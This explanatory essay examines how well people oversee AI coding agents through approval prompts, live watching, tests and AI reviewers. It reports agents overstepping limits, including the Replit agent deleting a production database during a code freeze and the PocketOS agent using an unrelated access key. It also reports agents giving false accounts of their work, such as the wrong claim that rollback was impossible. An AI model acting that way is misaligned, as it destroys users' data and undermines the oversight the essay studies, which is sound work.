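In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an AI office assistant. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor may see only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send that report to the auditor. The approval prompt shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem.

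In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of participants approved or denied each action.

| | Bad requests per person | Share refused |
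|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: any prompt in a coding session | 1 | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: ordinary prompts | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan: approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

Bad requests were common in the two smaller experiments, and people notice more errors when they expect them. The participants also only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers had coding to do. Yan's participants read plain-English descriptions instead of technical commands. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when unsafe requests are rare.

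The requests also varied in seriousness. In Yan's group that reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, but only 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people would stop a disaster.

Hossain and colleagues also varied what the approval prompt showed. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 32.5% when they could also see the request's exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24% when the prompt organized the same facts around the action's consequence, for example by stating that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. Only 20 people used each version, so the drop from 32.5% to 24% could be due to chance. The better-informed participants also took about twice as long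 per decision and refused more legitimate requests (14% compared with 8%).

In another group in Yan's study, an automated reviewer could allow an action or refer it to the participant, but could not block it. It referred all seven excessive actions, and participants approved them 46% of the time. A check that refers decisions to a person still depends on that person's judgment. Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks the action instead of referring it, and the agent looks for another way to do the task.

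### What developers say about prompts

Developers describe similar habits in surveys. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests.

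About three quarters also said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers did the same, it rarely led them to refuse. The surveyed practitioners may be more careful than the testers, or may overestimate their own care. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference, which is a good reason to be wary of permanent rules created by "don't ask again".

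Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who didn't. Those who knew of problems may be heavier users, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

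*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, like Anthropic, considers approval fatigue a core weakness of confirmation prompts. Something similar may happen when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on the code. They may have learned that the agents' work was usually good, but approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period.

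### When to check by hand

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. In March, the company wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

Anthropic gives this advice even though its testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. A developer who sees one prompt a week, about a database they run, should be more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a tester answering a fiftieth prompt about someone else's project. The developer knows which database holds the real orders and can spend ten minutes checking the command. However, Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether this makes a difference.

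Saving human approval for a few serious actions also requires deciding in advance which actions are serious. In the bookshop, the developer could require approval for any command that accesses the orders database and let the tests run without it. Only the automated check could stop a dangerous action that nobody had thought to list.

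## What can a live watcher catch that a later reviewer cannot?

The best argument for live watching is that someone watching the bookshop agent might notice a dangerous command that nobody had thought to list, and press Escape to stop it. A watcher can also halt a wrong approach before the agent builds more on it, give the agent information it lacks, and see steps that don't appear in the diff. A reviewer can do some of this later, so the case for watching depends on how much harm the delay would do.

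### Stopping an action that can't be undone

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant no changes were allowed. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

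Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days but probably wasn't watching when it deleted the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he suspected it had happened "between my last session and now". 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that the agent told him the system had worked "when you last logged in". Neither account gives the time of the deletion or shows what was on his screen, so he could have had the project open and missed it.

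Even a live watcher would have had little time to intervene. The agent wrote afterwards that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", though its account isn't reliable. Nothing in the command it admitted to running, "npm run db:push", indicates that it would delete data. But a watcher wouldn't have needed to know that, because any change to the database broke the freeze.

The loss was also reversible. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried the rollback feature and it worked. As The Stack points out, Replit's documentation stated that a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

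An incident in February 2026 is a better test of live watching, because the user was present and reading the agent's messages. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code deleted the platform that runs his online courses. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built.

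Grigorev caught the first problem. He saw the agent creating a long list of systems that already existed, stopped it and asked why. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had started building everything again and had created some duplicates before he stopped the agent.

The agent then began deleting the duplicates, while Grigorev copied the old state file across. He didn't notice the agent replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent said it would run "terraform destroy", because removing the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev read this, found it logical and let the agent go ahead. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours later.

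In this incident, the user had a warning containing the word "destroy" and time to act on it. He approved of the plan because he had missed an earlier, duller step that made it dangerous. One incident can't show how often watchers succeed, and published incidents probably make watchers look less effective than they are, because people seldom write about a disaster they prevented.

Sometimes the dangerous action is too fast to stop. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single request to the hosting company deleted the database in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. The request also deleted the backups, which were stored in the same place. Crane doesn't say whether anyone was watching. A watcher's best chance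 to intervene would have been earlier, when the agent took an access key from a file unrelated to its task.

### Halting a wrong approach and supplying knowledge

In *Sharp Tools*, first titled *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent on 33 real bugs and feature requests in projects the developers had contributed to. The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons and solved 16 of the other 29. They solved 83% of the issues when they split the work into steps and checked each result before going on, compared with 38% when they gave the agent the whole issue at once.

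That gap is weak evidence about live watching. Participants followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts, and the paper reports no difference in this rate between the two strategies. They stopped the agent early in only 11% of prompts. Someone who works in small steps can stop a wrong approach without interrupting the agent, by reading the result and changing the next instruction.

The developers may have succeeded because they detected more errors or because they steered the agent better. The paper compares success rates for three things they did:

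| What the developer did | Issues solved when they did this | Issues solved when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent expert knowledge of the project | 14 of 22 (64%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Wrote some code by hand | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 10 of 19 (53%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Sharing knowledge and writing code are forms of steering, and both were associated with success. Testing, the closest of the three to error detection, was not. But the last row doesn't show that testing is useless, because people test more when something seems wrong. Also, an issue counted as solved if the developer was satisfied with the result, so a developer who found a silent defect by testing might have reported a failure that would otherwise have been reported as a success.

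Steering and detection also overlap. Developers gave expert knowledge in 49% of prompts that asked for new code and in 65% of those that asked for corrections. They may often have realised what information the agent lacked only when they saw its work. This supports looking at the work early, and fits Anthropic's finding that the most common reason for interrupting is to supply missing context or corrections. But after a short turn, a developer can usually see what the agent lacked by checking the result, without watching the turn.

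Kumar and colleagues didn't assign the strategies at random, so the choice of task could explain part of the gap. One participant handed over self-contained issues whole and gave more guidance on those that touched many parts of the code. If others did the same, the issues handled step by step were harder, and the true benefit is larger than the figures suggest. But developers who know a project well may be better both at dividing up an issue and at solving it, which would exaggerate the benefit. Participants who had recently made more than ten changes to their project did give the agent expert knowledge more often (in 70% of requests for code, compared with 48% for the other participants).

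The type of issue also mattered, since participants solved all five bugs that affected only the user interface but 5 of the 13 other bugs. The paper doesn't break these results down by strategy. Some participants first gave the agent the whole issue and switched to smaller steps when that failed. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models would solve many more issues from a single prompt, so the gap between the two strategies is probably smaller now. I trust the direction of the result more than its size, but the result is more about working in small steps than about watching the agent.

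When an agent takes a wrong approach, watching it live is better than checking between turns only if the turns are long. Stopping a 45-second turn halfway saves about 20 seconds, while stopping a 45-minute run after five minutes saves 40 minutes and the work of untangling what the agent would have built.

Watchers also have to be willing to stop the agent. One participant in the study saw that the agent was going the wrong way but waited for it to finish because they were "scared it will break something".

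### Steps that leave no mark in the diff

In another session that Kumar and colleagues observed, a developer was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests unprompted, deleting the log. One participant abandoned an issue after a long series of the agent's commands damaged the project's setup. A diff wouldn't show either problem, or that Grigorev's agent had swapped the state file.

People seem to be warier of commands than of edits. The paper reports that participants stopped the agent in 61% of responses that included terminal commands and 21% of those that didn't. Both figures are well above the 11% reported for all prompts, so the three figures can't all measure the same thing.

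Someone who reads a saved trace an hour later would see the same commands a live watcher sees. If they can find the important steps, they lose only the chance to prevent damage, and can still find out what happened and repair some of it.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a trace helps AI reviewers. They collected 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to fix issues in Python projects. Hidden tests showed that 101 were defective, and in 76 of those the agent had left out something the issue required. One issue required Django, a web framework, to accept only true or false for a certain option. The agent added a check and a test, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the check still accepted 1.

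In a first set of 32 attempts, the smallest reviewer accepted all nine omissions when it saw only the diff. The full trace did not give any of the six reviewers the best balance between catching defects and rejecting correct work, and one reviewer caught only 17% of omissions with it.

Organised notes about the changes and possible gaps made reviewers more likely to reject patches, whether or not they were defective. On the other 122 attempts, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of defects with such notes but rejected 62% of the correct patches. It made no mistakes when the researchers gave it the results of the hidden tests, but those tests also defined which patches were defective, so it only had to read the result. Without access to the hidden tests, an automated process that wrote its own tests caught 76% of defects and rejected 66% of correct patches.

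The study suggests that reading more of the agent's record is a poor way for people to find an omission. A missing check appears in neither the trace nor the diff, but running the right test exposes it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants also had to think of that test.

The study by Guo and colleagues used only models as reviewers, so its percentages don't apply to people. The models read a finished record and couldn't interrupt the agent. They also hadn't written the request, whereas a developer knows what they meant by it. The study scored only whether the final patch was correct, so an agent that deleted a database but produced a correct patch would have passed. It therefore doesn't measure how much a trace helps with dangerous actions.

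### Errors the agent would have fixed anyway

A live watcher sees the agent's unfinished work, including mistakes it is about to correct. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) measured some of these mistakes in a 21,000-line Python tool written entirely by Claude, including the tests. A project's history normally records only the code the agent committed (saved as a finished step), so Leith searched the session transcripts for tests that failed, then passed after an edit.

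Of the 105 pieces of code-writing he could check, 15 (14.3%) contained a real error that the tests exposed and the agent fixed before committing. Eight of the errors were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three, the agent had changed the program correctly but hadn't updated an older test. The bookshop agent did the same when it made delivery free and a test still expected a delivery charge on an $80 order, and a watcher would have gained nothing by interrupting at that point.

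The transcripts also contain deliberate changes that look like errors. The agent sometimes broke its own code to confirm that a test would fail, then restored it. Someone who saw only the broken line might well stop the agent during a useful check.

The 14.3% leaves out errors that no test exposed, such as the bookshop's $50 bug, so it isn't the share of errors that agents repair, and we can't use it to work out how often waiting would have been safe. The figures also come from one project with one user. They count fixes made before a commit, some of which may have come several turns after the mistake or been prompted by the user.

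A watcher who sees a mistake therefore has to guess whether the agent will fix it. Interrupting saves time on average if

(1 − chance the agent fixes it alone) × time saved by stopping now > time the interruption costs

Suppose interrupting the agent takes two minutes and saves 15 if the agent wouldn't have fixed the mistake itself. If it fixes 80% of such mistakes alone, interrupting saves 3 minutes on average, which is more than the interruption takes. If it fixes 90%, the average saving is only 1.5 minutes, so waiting is better. Waiting is also usually better when a test fails, because the agent can see the failure too. Interrupting makes more sense when the agent has misread the request, because no failing test alerts it to the mistake. It also makes sense when the agent is about to delete the only copy of something, because the agent can't repair that mistake afterward.

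Asking the agent what it is doing disrupts its work less than stopping it, but the answer may be wrong. Leith used two AI models to check Claude's replies to the user against the project's files, and both found at least one factual error in more than a fifth of them.

### When watching is worth the time

An example with invented figures shows how these costs compare. An agent works for 30 minutes on a task. Watching it throughout takes the developer 30 minutes, and reading and testing the finished change takes 15. In one run in 100, the agent deletes a database. A watcher stops half of these deletions in time, and a final reviewer can't stop any. To keep the sum simple, assume that both find equally many ordinary bugs. The expected cost in developer time is

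checking time + chance of a deletion × chance that nobody stops it × time to recover

If a good backup exists, recovery takes an hour. If not, staff need 100 hours (6,000 minutes) to rebuild the data:

| | Watching the whole run | One final review |
|---|---|---|
| With a backup | 30 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 60 = 30.3 minutes | 15 + 0.01 × 60 = 15.6 minutes |
| Without a backup | 30 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 6,000 = 60 minutes | 15 + 0.01 × 6,000 = 75 minutes |

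The agent is equally dangerous and the watcher equally alert in both rows. The answer reverses only because the damage is harder to undo in one row than in the other.

Watching also saves some ordinary rework, but not enough to change the first row. If one run in ten takes a wrong approach and stopping it early saves 20 minutes, watching saves an average of two minutes per run but takes 15 extra minutes. About three runs in four would have to take a wrong approach for the time saved to match the time spent watching.

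The second row depends heavily on how good the watcher is. Watching without a backup is worthwhile only if the watcher stops more than a quarter of the deletions. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, even though a prompt paused the agent for them. At that rate, watching would take up about 82 minutes, again more than the final review.

The assumption about ordinary bugs also favors the watcher, since a reviewer can run tests and spend as long as they like on each line. A developer who watches the run and then reviews it spends 45 minutes checking. Without a backup, the expected total is 75 minutes, the same as for the review alone.

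Watching only the risky part would take less time. If the agent needs the database for three of the 30 minutes, watching those and reviewing the change at the end reduces the expected time to 48 minutes. But the developer has to know in advance which three minutes matter. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it deleted the real data, so Crane would have had little reason to watch at that moment.

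## What helps people catch more than watching does?

A developer who can't tell which three minutes of a run matter needs help that doesn't depend on looking at the right moment. Researchers and companies have suggested many remedies, from agents that stop at set points to AI reviewers that read the finished change. Few have measured whether people then catch more errors:

| Remedy | Tested with people? | Effect on errors caught |
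|---|---|---|
| Check-ins at milestones | Yes, with agents that don't write code | Not measured, but people finished sooner |
| Smaller changes | Only in records of ordinary work | Probably more, by an uncertain amount |
| Tests written from the requirements | Yes, in 1985 | About as many as reading finds, but different ones |
| A checklist of requirements beside the trace | Yes, with a web agent | None |
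| A display of the values the code produces | Not with coding agents, it seems | Unknown |
| An agent that learns when to ask | No | Unknown |
| Highlighting of risky lines | No | Unknown |
| A review by another AI | Yes | None with a 2024 model, but large when the review was complete |

### Check-ins at milestones

The main evidence for milestones is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which extra check-ins during a run cut the total time by 13.5%. The effect depended on when the agent made its mistake. Check-ins cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but they added 4.5% when it came late.

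Every run in that comparison contained a mistake. On a faultless run a check-in can only add time, so the average saving shrinks as agents improve. Check-ins saved 36 seconds per run in the experiment. If they add 10 seconds to a faultless run, they save time on average only when more than about 22% of runs go wrong:

0.22 × 36 ≈ 0.78 × 10

The researchers planned the check-ins for agents that would finish only about a third of their tasks without a mistake. Current coding agents usually do much better, so they would need fewer check-ins.

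A check-in also covers only what the agent shows at that point. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error. If the bookshop agent had asked the developer to approve "free delivery for large orders", the developer would have agreed, and the agent would then have written the wrong comparison sign.

People may not know which tasks need check-ins either. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted fewer check-ins when an agent was filling a shopping cart because the task seemed simple, but agents often failed at it.

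### An agent that learns when to ask

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent of the same name that adjusts its check-ins to the developer. They first surveyed 21 software engineers, 20 of whom used coding agents at least weekly. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

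Hedwig first compares each action with fixed rules, such as never writing to the folder that holds production settings. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so the model can't talk its way past them. If no rule applies, Hedwig calculates a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

Each x describes a feature of the action, such as how many lines it changes, how risky that kind of change is, how often the developer has refused similar ones, or how confident the model is. Each w is a weight, and b is a constant. In the paper's demonstration, Hedwig carried out actions without comment if they scored above 0.90, carried out those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for later inspection, and stopped to ask about any below 0.20.

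Hedwig adjusts the weights after each decision the developer makes. For example, it asks less often about a minor file after the developer approves five edits to it, and more often about another area after three refusals there. The model can also ask a question when it has to make a design choice, and Hedwig adds the developer's past corrections to later prompts.

To test this, the researchers invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, and trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions from each. Hedwig then did two small tasks with 11 edits in total. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with written instructions describing each developer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which edits called for a check-in:

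| | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer | 4 | Asked 6 times, including all 4 | Asked twice, both needed |
| Permissive developer | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

Hedwig asked whenever the cautious developer would have wanted it to, but it also asked some needless questions. Shukla and colleagues present the test as an illustration, with one run per condition and no human participants. It measures whether the agent asks, not whether anyone then spots an error.

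Learning from approvals also has a weakness. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. If developers approve by reflex, Hedwig will learn to stop requesting approval for actions they should have refused, though its fixed rules would still apply.

One of the weights also moved in an odd direction. The cautious developer refused risky kinds of change, but according to the paper's explanation of the signs, learning from those refusals made Hedwig treat riskier kinds of change more leniently. The weight for past refusals moved in a sensible direction and may have compensated, since Hedwig did ask the cautious developer more often.

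### Tests and checklists

Before the agent starts, the bookshop developer could write down the correct delivery charges for baskets of $49.99, $50 and $50.01. The agent's code would fail on the $50 basket. The test works because the developer took the expected charges from the request and not from the code.

Basili and Selby's 1985 study is still the best measurement of testing from the specification. In it, this testing found about as many faults as reading the code did, but different kinds. Tests written by a second AI are independent of the first agent but can be wrong. In Guo and colleagues' study, the automated test-writer rejected most of the correct patches.

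A test helps only if somebody thinks of it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that many people ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect. A checklist of requirements might prompt better tests. Fagan's inspectors and Müller's student reviewers both used checklists, but neither study compared the same review with and without a checklist.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested something close to a checklist. Twelve people each judged eight finished answers from a web agent, half of which were wrong. They saw the ordinary trace for all eight answers. For four of the answers, they also saw a list of the agent's assumptions and a list of the task's requirements, with each requirement marked by a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Every item linked to the relevant part of the trace.

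With the list, people judged 77% of answers correctly (37 of 48), compared with 73% (35 of 48) without it. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the correct answers. When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the list and 271 without it. The list also made them more confident when they missed an error (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

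The ticks probably contributed to that confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning included a false claim that a requirement was met, the list showed a green tick. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to expect one from a list that repeats the agent's assessment of its own work.

Displays seem to help more when they show facts the person didn't have, as the fuller prompts did in Hossain and colleagues' office-assistant experiment. For code, a display might list requirements that no test covers ("basket of exactly $50: untested") or run the function on several values and show the results. This is promising because Dissanayake and colleagues' participants usually recognised a defect once they had evidence that revealed it, but a person or program still has to choose which cases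 to check, such as the $50 basket.

### What AI reviewers find

A second AI can look for errors as well as present evidence. Three benchmarks from autumn 2026 give very different impressions of how well this works:

| The reviewer's task | Errors to find | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Review a change that introduced a security flaw | 265 | 78.1% |
| Review a change that introduced a bug | 1,000 | 71.9%, in its first five comments |
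| Search a whole project for bugs its maintainers later fixed | 2,457 | 20.8% |

The first row comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* They gave eight agents real changes to nine projects, including the Firefox browser, without mentioning that each change contained a flaw. A flaw counted as found only if an agent explained its cause correctly. Together, the eight agents found 91.3% of the flaws. A developer who read only the best agent's first comment on each change would have seen between 46% and 56% of them.

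In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the changes that introduced them. The best model in February 2026 caught 47.7% of the bugs, and the best in July caught 71.9%, for about $3 and ten minutes per change. The catch rate fell by up to 25.5% on two large company codebases, where bugs more often depended on code or knowledge outside the diff.

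The third task comes from *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 20 projects as they stood in January 2025 and asked them to find the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

The agents scored low on that task mainly because they had much more code to search and searched it in a single session. In the first two benchmarks, the agent gets a diff that contains the error, with a median of 189 changed lines in the second benchmark, while in the third it gets a project of 57,000 lines on average. A single plain session found less than 1% of the bugs, and the catch rate rose roughly tenfold when the researchers split the projects into 740 separate searches.

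The other cause is that an agent gets credit in the third benchmark for finding a real bug only if the maintainers fixed it within those 18 months. The 20.8% therefore measures agreement with maintainers as well as skill. Wrong calculations and comparisons, like the bookshop bug, made up 18.5% of what agents reported and 9.9% of what maintainers fixed. Maintainers more often fixed code that didn't handle some input it should have.

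Reviewing agents usually find the right file but often miss the bug in it. Across six leading models, Yang, He and colleagues found that agents opened the defective file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. This means that 30% of the runs that commented on the right file missed the bug. Similarly, in 68% of misses on the security benchmark, the agent commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. In one case, a nine-line change to the download tool curl made it use memory it had already released. All eight agents commented on that file, but four said that curl had failed to release the memory.

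The size of a change affects AI reviewers as well as people. In the second benchmark, a change one standard deviation larger than average (on a logarithmic scale) cut the odds of catching a bug by about 41%, other things being equal. An agent that catches 70% of bugs in average-sized changes would catch about 58% in those larger ones.

### False alarms

A developer has to read every comment, including the wrong ones. The best agent in the second benchmark made about six comments per change, at most one of which was about the known bug. The benchmark doesn't distinguish whether the others were real problems, trivial points or mistakes. Yang, Yang and colleagues also tested repaired versions of their 265 changes. The AI model that graded the reports never ruled that the removed flaw was still present. But the researchers warn that this doesn't give a false alarm rate, because an agent could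 still have wrongly reported the removed flaw.

Paina and colleagues checked whether agents' bug reports were correct. At most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched a bug that maintainers fixed, but a panel of AI models tried to reproduce a sample of the unmatched bugs and confirmed 84% as real. The researchers graded 180 reports by hand and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict. The share of valid reports varied from 64% to 95% depending on the model.

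The setup that found 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs produced 8,285 reports. If 15% were wrong, there would be over 1,200 false alarms. Reading all the reports would take 276 hours at two minutes each, and the maintainers might not fix many of the real bugs for years.

### People and AI reviewers together

AI reviewers make false claims and people miss bugs, so combining them seems sensible. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues ran an early test in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to write comments on code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed it, typically for about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. One of its comments pointed out the flaw in a "safedir" function like the one a participant in Perry and colleagues'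 experiment had accepted.

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. The edited reviews covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT's alone, with fewer invented bugs. The contractors contributed mainly by filtering the AI's list, often deleting comments but rarely adding any.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found the same habit among 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. Each reviewed up to three small programs with planted issues, one without help, one starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4) and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but told participants it came from an AI.

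| Starting point | Median share of planted issues reported | Different lines commented on, all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers who started from them added little. They looked mainly at the code ChatGPT had flagged, reported more minor issues than developers working alone, and saved no time.

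The complete review made a large difference, but all its comments on the planted issues were correct, so we can't tell from that condition whether developers would have rejected wrong ones. Most of the planted issues affected how easy the code was to maintain, not whether it worked. Each condition had 24 reviews, so the medians are rough.

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since 2024. If developers still report most of the errors these reviewers flag, they should now catch more with AI help than without it. No experiment seems to have tested this on people using 2026 models.

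Yang, He and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark. By design, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change joined the shared code and missed the other half. The agent found 64.2% of the half they missed:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

This assumes that people would review just as carefully with the AI's comments in front of them and would accept every correct one. Results from Tufano and colleagues cast doubt on the first assumption. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have written their own. People should then still catch the errors they would have found alone, but the researchers didn't test this order, and it would save less effort.

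*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) presents Spotlight, a tool that shows reviewers the few parts of a diff that most need attention. The evaluation used a benchmark, so it doesn't measure whether people catch more bugs. The benefit would depend on how often the highlighted parts contain the bug. Suppose a reviewer normally finds 50% of bugs, but with highlighting finds 80% of those in the highlighted parts and only 20% of those elsewhere. Highlighting then helps only if more than half of the bugs are in the highlighted parts.

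### Asking the agent to check itself

The easiest way to get an AI review is to ask the agent that wrote the code to check it again. If the bookshop agent wrote the code on the assumption that delivery should be free on orders over $50, it will reread the line, find that it matches that assumption and report no problems. It may even write another test for a $60 order.

How much a clean result should reassure the developer depends on how often faulty code would also get one. Suppose 80% of the agent's changes are correct, and correct code passes any check 95% of the time. Faulty code passes the agent's own check 80% of the time but an independent check only 30% of the time. Then the chance that a change is correct after passing is:

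own check: 0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80) ≈ 83%

independent check: 0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 93%

In this example with invented figures, the agent's own check moves the developer from 80% to only 83%, because an agent reviewing its own code tends to repeat the mistake it made when writing it.

Even a new session can adopt the author's mistake from the surrounding text. In one task from Yang, He and colleagues' benchmark, every model approved a faulty condition because it had read in a code comment and in the description of the change that the condition worked as intended. Anthropic's auto mode avoids part of this problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the model that checks its commands.

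A second review of the same material adds little. Yang, He and colleagues had a second agent improve the first agent's review. This raised the catch rate from 65.6% to 67.1% for bugs that people had caught before merging and from 49% to 52% for bugs they had missed, at roughly double the cost. They did not test an agent checking its own code, where a misunderstanding carried over from writing it could matter more.

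A different model can still miss the same errors as the first. All eight agents in the security benchmark missed the same 23 of 265 flaws. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would have been about 1 in 5,400, so the expected number of such flaws would have been close to zero. Some flaws are hard for any reviewer, but a second AI's approval is still weaker evidence than its catch rate suggests. In the second benchmark, merging reviews from three different models helped no more than merging three from the same model.

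New information helps people catch more errors than watching does. McAleese and colleagues note that earlier attempts at self-correction worked more clearly when the model got outside information. Running the code is one way to get it, but reviewing agents ran code in only about 8% of their turns. In one case, an agent ran a video downloader on about 25 archived web pages and found a fault that other models had missed. The agent that wrote the code can run it too, and the result is good evidence if the expected answer comes from another source. In the bookshop example, that means testing a $50 basket and checking the result against the developer's original message.
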